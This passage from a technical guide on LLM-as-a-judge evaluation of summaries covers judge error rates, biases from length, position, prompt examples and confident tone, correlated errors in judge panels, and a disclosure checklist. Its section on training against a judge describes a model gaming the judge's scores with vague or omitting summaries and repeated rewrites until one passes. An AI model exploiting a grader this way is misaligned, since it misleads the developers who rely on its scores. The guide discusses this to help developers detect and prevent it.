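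GPT-5 found no sign in GPT-5-mini's summaries of 24 percent of the changes to anatomical terms. The figure was 22 percent for words expressing certainty, 21 percent for descriptions such as "substantial", 8 percent for names of diseases and 52 percent for the word "suspicious". In each case, the summary may have left out the change or GPT-5 may have overlooked it. To test the judge alone, a person has to confirm that the change is in the summary.

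On 105 summaries, GPT-5 agreed with two radiologists at macro-F1 scores of 0.55 and 0.56, while the radiologists agreed with each other at 0.53. Paschali and colleagues call these scores comparable, but all three are low. The judge may be as good as a radiologist, or the labels may be too inconsistent to tell.

Of 100 unsupported additions in the reviewed summaries, 45 were recommendations for follow-up care, 15 were added reasoning and 12 were changes in certainty. Only two were invented diseases. A test set for medical summaries should therefore include many examples of added advice, which looks helpful and which a judge could easily pass by mistake.

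### Known biases

A judge's verdict may also depend on things unrelated to the source. Researchers have mostly measured these biases in judges that choose between two outputs, so they may be smaller when a judge checks one output against a source.

A judge that prefers answers from its own model family may be biased, or those answers may be better. To separate bias from quality, *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared how judges from four model families treated the same answers. On average, a family's answers got 6.7 points more support from its own judge than from the others. In source checking, however, Selvam and Ghosh found almost no such effect. Judges caught planted errors in their own model's answers 0.5 points less often than other judges did, and the difference could be due to chance. To check for this bias, a developer can have a judge from another family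 grade the same outputs and compare the errors each judge catches.

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models mark answers to 600 hard questions, with the correct answers supplied. The models' average accuracy was 96.5 percent. False passes (wrong answers marked correct) made up 81 percent of the errors with a minimal prompt but only 52 percent with a detailed one. Accuracy alone doesn't show this change, so a developer should measure false passes and false alarms separately.

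Examples in the prompt can also make a judge lenient. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge shown examples of mostly acceptable answers accepted 86 percent of answers on one dataset, 29.5 percentage points more than people did. Examples of mostly unacceptable answers didn't make it noticeably stricter than people. A balanced set is safer.

**Length.** Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* that the longer of two summaries won 74 percent of decided comparisons, and 57 percent once they held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length. Some of the longer summaries may have been better, so a cleaner check for a consistency judge is to repeat the supported claims around a known error and see whether the judge still finds it. Results for short and long outputs are also worth comparing,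 because *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that the effect of length on accuracy varied by dataset.

When Zarei and colleagues reversed the order of two summaries of similar length, the judges' preferences changed in 24 to 53 percent of pairs. The judges usually favored the summary next to the article in the prompt. Letting them declare a tie and reflect on each criterion cut disagreements between the two orders by 44 to 65 percent. Stronger judges are less affected, but one in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) still changed 14.7 percent of its verdicts. Judging one output at a time avoids the problem. A developer who needs comparisons should run both orders and count a reversal as a tie.

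*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a confident tone misleads judges by rewriting wrong answers in assertive language and correct ones in hesitant language. Three judges still chose the correct answer 92 to 99 percent of the time. Invented citations and academic jargon reduced accuracy to between 51 and 79 percent. Adding a warning about false authority to the prompt raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 79 to 91 percent. These judges had no source text, so a consistency judge, which has one to check against, may do better. A developer can test this by adding "according to a 2025 study" to an unsupported claim and seeing whether the verdict changes.

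### Using several judges

Averaging the verdicts of several judges removes some of the mistakes that only one judge makes, but not the mistakes they share, and they share many. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label sentence pairs as entailment, neutral or contradiction, the same relations a consistency judge must recognize. The majority choice of 100 people counted as the correct label.

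The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

> effective votes = judges / (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation)
>
> 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

At this level of correlation, a panel of any size could provide at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6, effective votes. The panel was right on 72.0 percent of the pairs and the best single judge on 71.8 percent. On another dataset, the best judge beat the panel by 84.2 to 77.7 percent. Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people disagreed about, so accuracy on ordinary claims should be higher.

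Unanimous panels were still wrong 9.1 percent of the time. When all nine judges were wrong, about half of their labels were "contradiction". Mistaking an unmentioned claim for a contradicted one makes no difference under the support standard, where both fail, but it causes a false alarm under the contradiction standard.

A panel of judges sometimes grades better than a single judge. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 model and prompt combinations amounted to about 2.6 effective votes, yet it beat every individual judge. Errors were more strongly correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a model from a new family helps more than adding a new prompt. But on ContextualJudgeBench, panels of three rarely beat their best member.

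*Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports that taking a vote among several judges doesn't correct their leniency. Letting a minority of judges veto an output helps only partly, and it causes more false alarms.

A sensible approach is to try two or three judges from different families and keep the panel only if it beats the best single judge on labelled outputs. Either way, split votes are good candidates for human review, since Kohli's panel was right on 91 percent of the pairs when the judges were unanimous and on 63 percent when they weren't.

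### When a model learns from the judge

A judge's mistakes matter more when a developer uses its scores to choose outputs, rewrite them or train a model. Suppose a judge passes 30 percent of inconsistent summaries, and a system rewrites an inconsistent summary until it passes. If every rewrite is still inconsistent and the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that the judge passes one within ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent.

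Vagueness and omission also become easy ways to score well on support. "The clinic had trouble with some equipment" has the same support score as the clean summary, 1.0, but its coverage score is 0, compared with 0.8 for the clean summary. A developer who trains a model on the support score therefore has to reward coverage too.

The coverage check needs testing too. *OSReward* (2026) examined judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. The judges accepted failures three times as often as they rejected successes, and their most common mistake was to accept unfinished work.

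The developer should set separate minimums for consistency and coverage, because an average would let a high score on one make up for a low score on the other. Keeping a judge from another model family and some human labelling out of training also helps. If the training judge's scores rise while those from the held-out judge and human labellers don't, the model is probably exploiting the training judge. The developer should then make a new set of edited outputs from the trained model, since its errors may no longer resemble those in the original test.

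### What a published score should disclose

Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis that found that fewer than 8 percent of language-generation studies that used a model as a judge had explicitly validated it against human judgment. Each item in the checklist below is followed by an invented entry for the clinic's grader.

| Disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| What the judge saw | The whole notice and the summary |
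| The rule for passing a claim | Support standard; platitudes left out; likely inferences fail |
| How the grader splits claims | One model and prompt for all summaries; 4.2 claims each on average |
| The judge | Exact model version, full prompt and settings; different family from the writing model |
| How verdicts become a score | Share of claims that pass; any wrong date fails the summary |
| Human labels | Two people labelled 200 summaries and found 40 inconsistent; kappa 0.70 |
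| The judge's errors | Passed 8 of the 40 inconsistent summaries; rejected 8 of the 160 consistent ones |
| Results of the edit test | Caught 29 of 30 swapped numbers but only 19 of 30 dropped qualifiers |
| Other results for the same outputs | Coverage, share of unmentioned claims, and number of empty or evasive outputs |
| Uncertainty | Margin of error, and whether the score is corrected for the judge's mistakes |
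| Use in training or selection | Nobody trained the model or chose its outputs with this judge |
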